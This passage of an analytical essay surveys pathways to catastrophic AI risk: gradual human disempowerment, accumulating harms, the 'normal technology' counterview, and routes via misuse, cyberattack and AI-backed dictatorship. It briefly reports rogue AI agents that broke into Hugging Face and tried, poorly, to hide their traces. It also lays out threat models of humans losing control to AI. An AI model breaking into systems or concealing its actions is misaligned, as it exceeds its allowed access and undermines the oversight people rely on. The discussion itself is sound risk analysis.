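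Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, most of that money would stop going to workers. Businesses would then have less reason to produce what workers want, and a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

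This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster competitor. Companies can copy AI workers, while human workers take years to train and are covered by minimum wages and safety rules. People who expect AI to take over a profession may stop training for it, which makes the profession more dependent on AI. Companies that grow rich through automation can use some of the money to lobby against limits on it.

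People might live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI systems made most of the decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count the loss of control as a great loss of human potential. In a worse version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work and people cannot afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes the disaster, so switching off one system would not stop it.

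Christiano described an early version of this in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while people become unable to get what they actually want. Kulveit and colleagues cite him on a related problem, that AI systems may do so much work so quickly that people cannot oversee it.

Making each AI system obedient would not prevent this, because each could do exactly what its owner asks while together they remove everyone else's influence. Governments could interrupt the process by redistributing income, giving citizens shares in AI companies or reserving certain decisions for people. But they would have to maintain those policies despite pressure from companies that would profit from ending them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some approaches, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible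 plan for stopping the process.

### Harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes what she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. She argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's view of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" overlooks this risk. In her main scenario, as summarised by Jedlička in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge and set off an irreversible collapse of society.

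Whether harms accumulate depends on how well society repairs them. Suppose each year brings new harm *h* and society repairs a fraction *r* of the damage *D* it already has. Then

next year's damage = (1 − *r*)*D* + *h*

and the damage settles at *h*/*r*. If the yearly harm is 5 and society repairs 20 per cent, the damage levels off at 25. If institutions weaken and repair only 5 per cent, the same yearly harm pushes the damage towards 100. A society that would collapse at 50 would get there in eight years. These numbers are invented, but they show that the harms need not grow for the danger to grow. It is enough that they weaken courts, newspapers, public trust or whatever else people use to put things right.

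Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues neglect this capacity for repair, including the feedback that makes matters worse but omitting the feedback that would counteract it. People form movements, elect different governments and change their minds. They also respond to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank, so a backlash could arrive long before AI takes most jobs. Recent events support him to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the public reaction to this year's incidents with AI agents as fierce, although the harm was relatively small.

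Kulveit and colleagues expect the profits from automation to influence both politics and public opinion, and they expect those who resist the pressure to automate to lose ground to those who do not. Whether resistance succeeds may depend on when it happens, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs workers. People therefore have more power to change course now than they would after most work was automated. But Jedlička thinks that social conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI might be as disruptive as the AI itself.

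### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By "normal" they mean that its effects will depend on the same slow processes as those of earlier technologies. Narayanan explained why in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers. Better models have to become useful products, then people have to adopt them, and then organisations have to change how they work, which takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little from swapping their steam engines for electric generators, and they took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around power that could go wherever they needed it.

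Most jobs also include work that AI isn't doing. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done, far less than the tenfold gain some people imagine. He adds that the number of working radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that the job would soon almost disappear, and that the number of working translators has been fairly stable although AI nearly matched them about a decade ago.

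Unreliability slows adoption further. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, but much less useful if it can fail unpredictably at any of them. Narayanan's team found that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will displace most workers within a few years, but a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument allows for a slow process. Narayanan's examples are reassuring only as long as people keep the work of deciding and taking responsibility, and Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests that they may not keep all of it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual initial effects do not make AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan accepts that his framework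 could stop applying after a break such as recursive self-improvement, but he doubts that this would suddenly put everyone out of work, because much of what limits progress lies outside computing. Clinical trials of new treatments, for example, often take 10 to 15 years.

Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. Unreliability is also less of a problem for a criminal than for a hospital, because the criminal can often try again after a failure.

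For misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, support for a free press and help for organisations with weak computer security. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They also estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If a country relied on keeping AI scarce, one leak or one cheaper training method could leave it exposed.

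The journalist Derek Thompson thinks this understates the problem. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments would have to keep extending such bans for them to work, and would probably gain only a few months. They concede that a delay could help defenders prepare, and that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. This underinvestment is a serious weakness in their case, since resilience measures protect people only once they are in place.

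They now say that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they think recent events support their expectation that problems will become visible while still small. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were bad at hiding their traces. That is encouraging about rogue agents, but less relevant to a gradual loss of human influence, which might look like prosperity.

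### Whether people could recover

*AI as Normal Technology* treats inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Humanity has recovered from plagues, world wars and tyrannies, so one might expect it to recover from these harms too.

This objection is strong for most kinds of misuse. Even an attack that killed hundreds of millions of people would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild, and engineers can usually repair a damaged power grid. Such disasters would be catastrophes by any ordinary standard, but they would not permanently end humanity's prospects. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone would be an exception, but Hong and colleagues' trial provides no evidence that AI has made it possible for a novice to produce one.

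History is less reassuring about dictatorship and gradual disempowerment. Past tyrannies needed their subjects' work and obedience, so their subjects could resist by withholding them. If AI supplied both, people would lose this means of recovery. The same would be true in an economy that no longer needed workers. Recovery would then depend on what people had kept, such as ownership of the machines, a working legal system or physical control of the power supply. It is uncertain whether AI will ever make people that dispensable, and the normal-technology view gives good reasons to think it would take a long time.

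### What each route would require

None of these routes needs a new training method or an AI with its own goals. They differ in how much more capable AI would have to become and how much its situation would have to change.

| Route | Goals | Ability | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A person supplies them | Probably more practical help than mid-2025 models gave novices | The attacker has access to a model and to a laboratory |
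| Cyberattack | A person supplies them | Possibly little more than present agents have | Important systems remain poorly defended |
| Dictatorship | A small group supplies them, and the AI obeys | Enough to replace most soldiers, officials and engineers | The group controls the AI, and rivals cannot match it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many owners supply them | Better or cheaper than people at most work | Institutions depend on AI and no longer on people |
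| Accumulating harms | Many users supply them | Present abilities may be enough | AI is in wide use and institutions are losing the capacity to repair damage |

The dictatorship and gradual disempowerment routes do require systems far more capable than today's, and in that sense they need a different kind of AI. But those systems need not be superintelligent. An employer will replace a worker with a machine that does the job slightly worse if it costs much less, and a dictator may prefer a mediocre machine soldier that never refuses an order.
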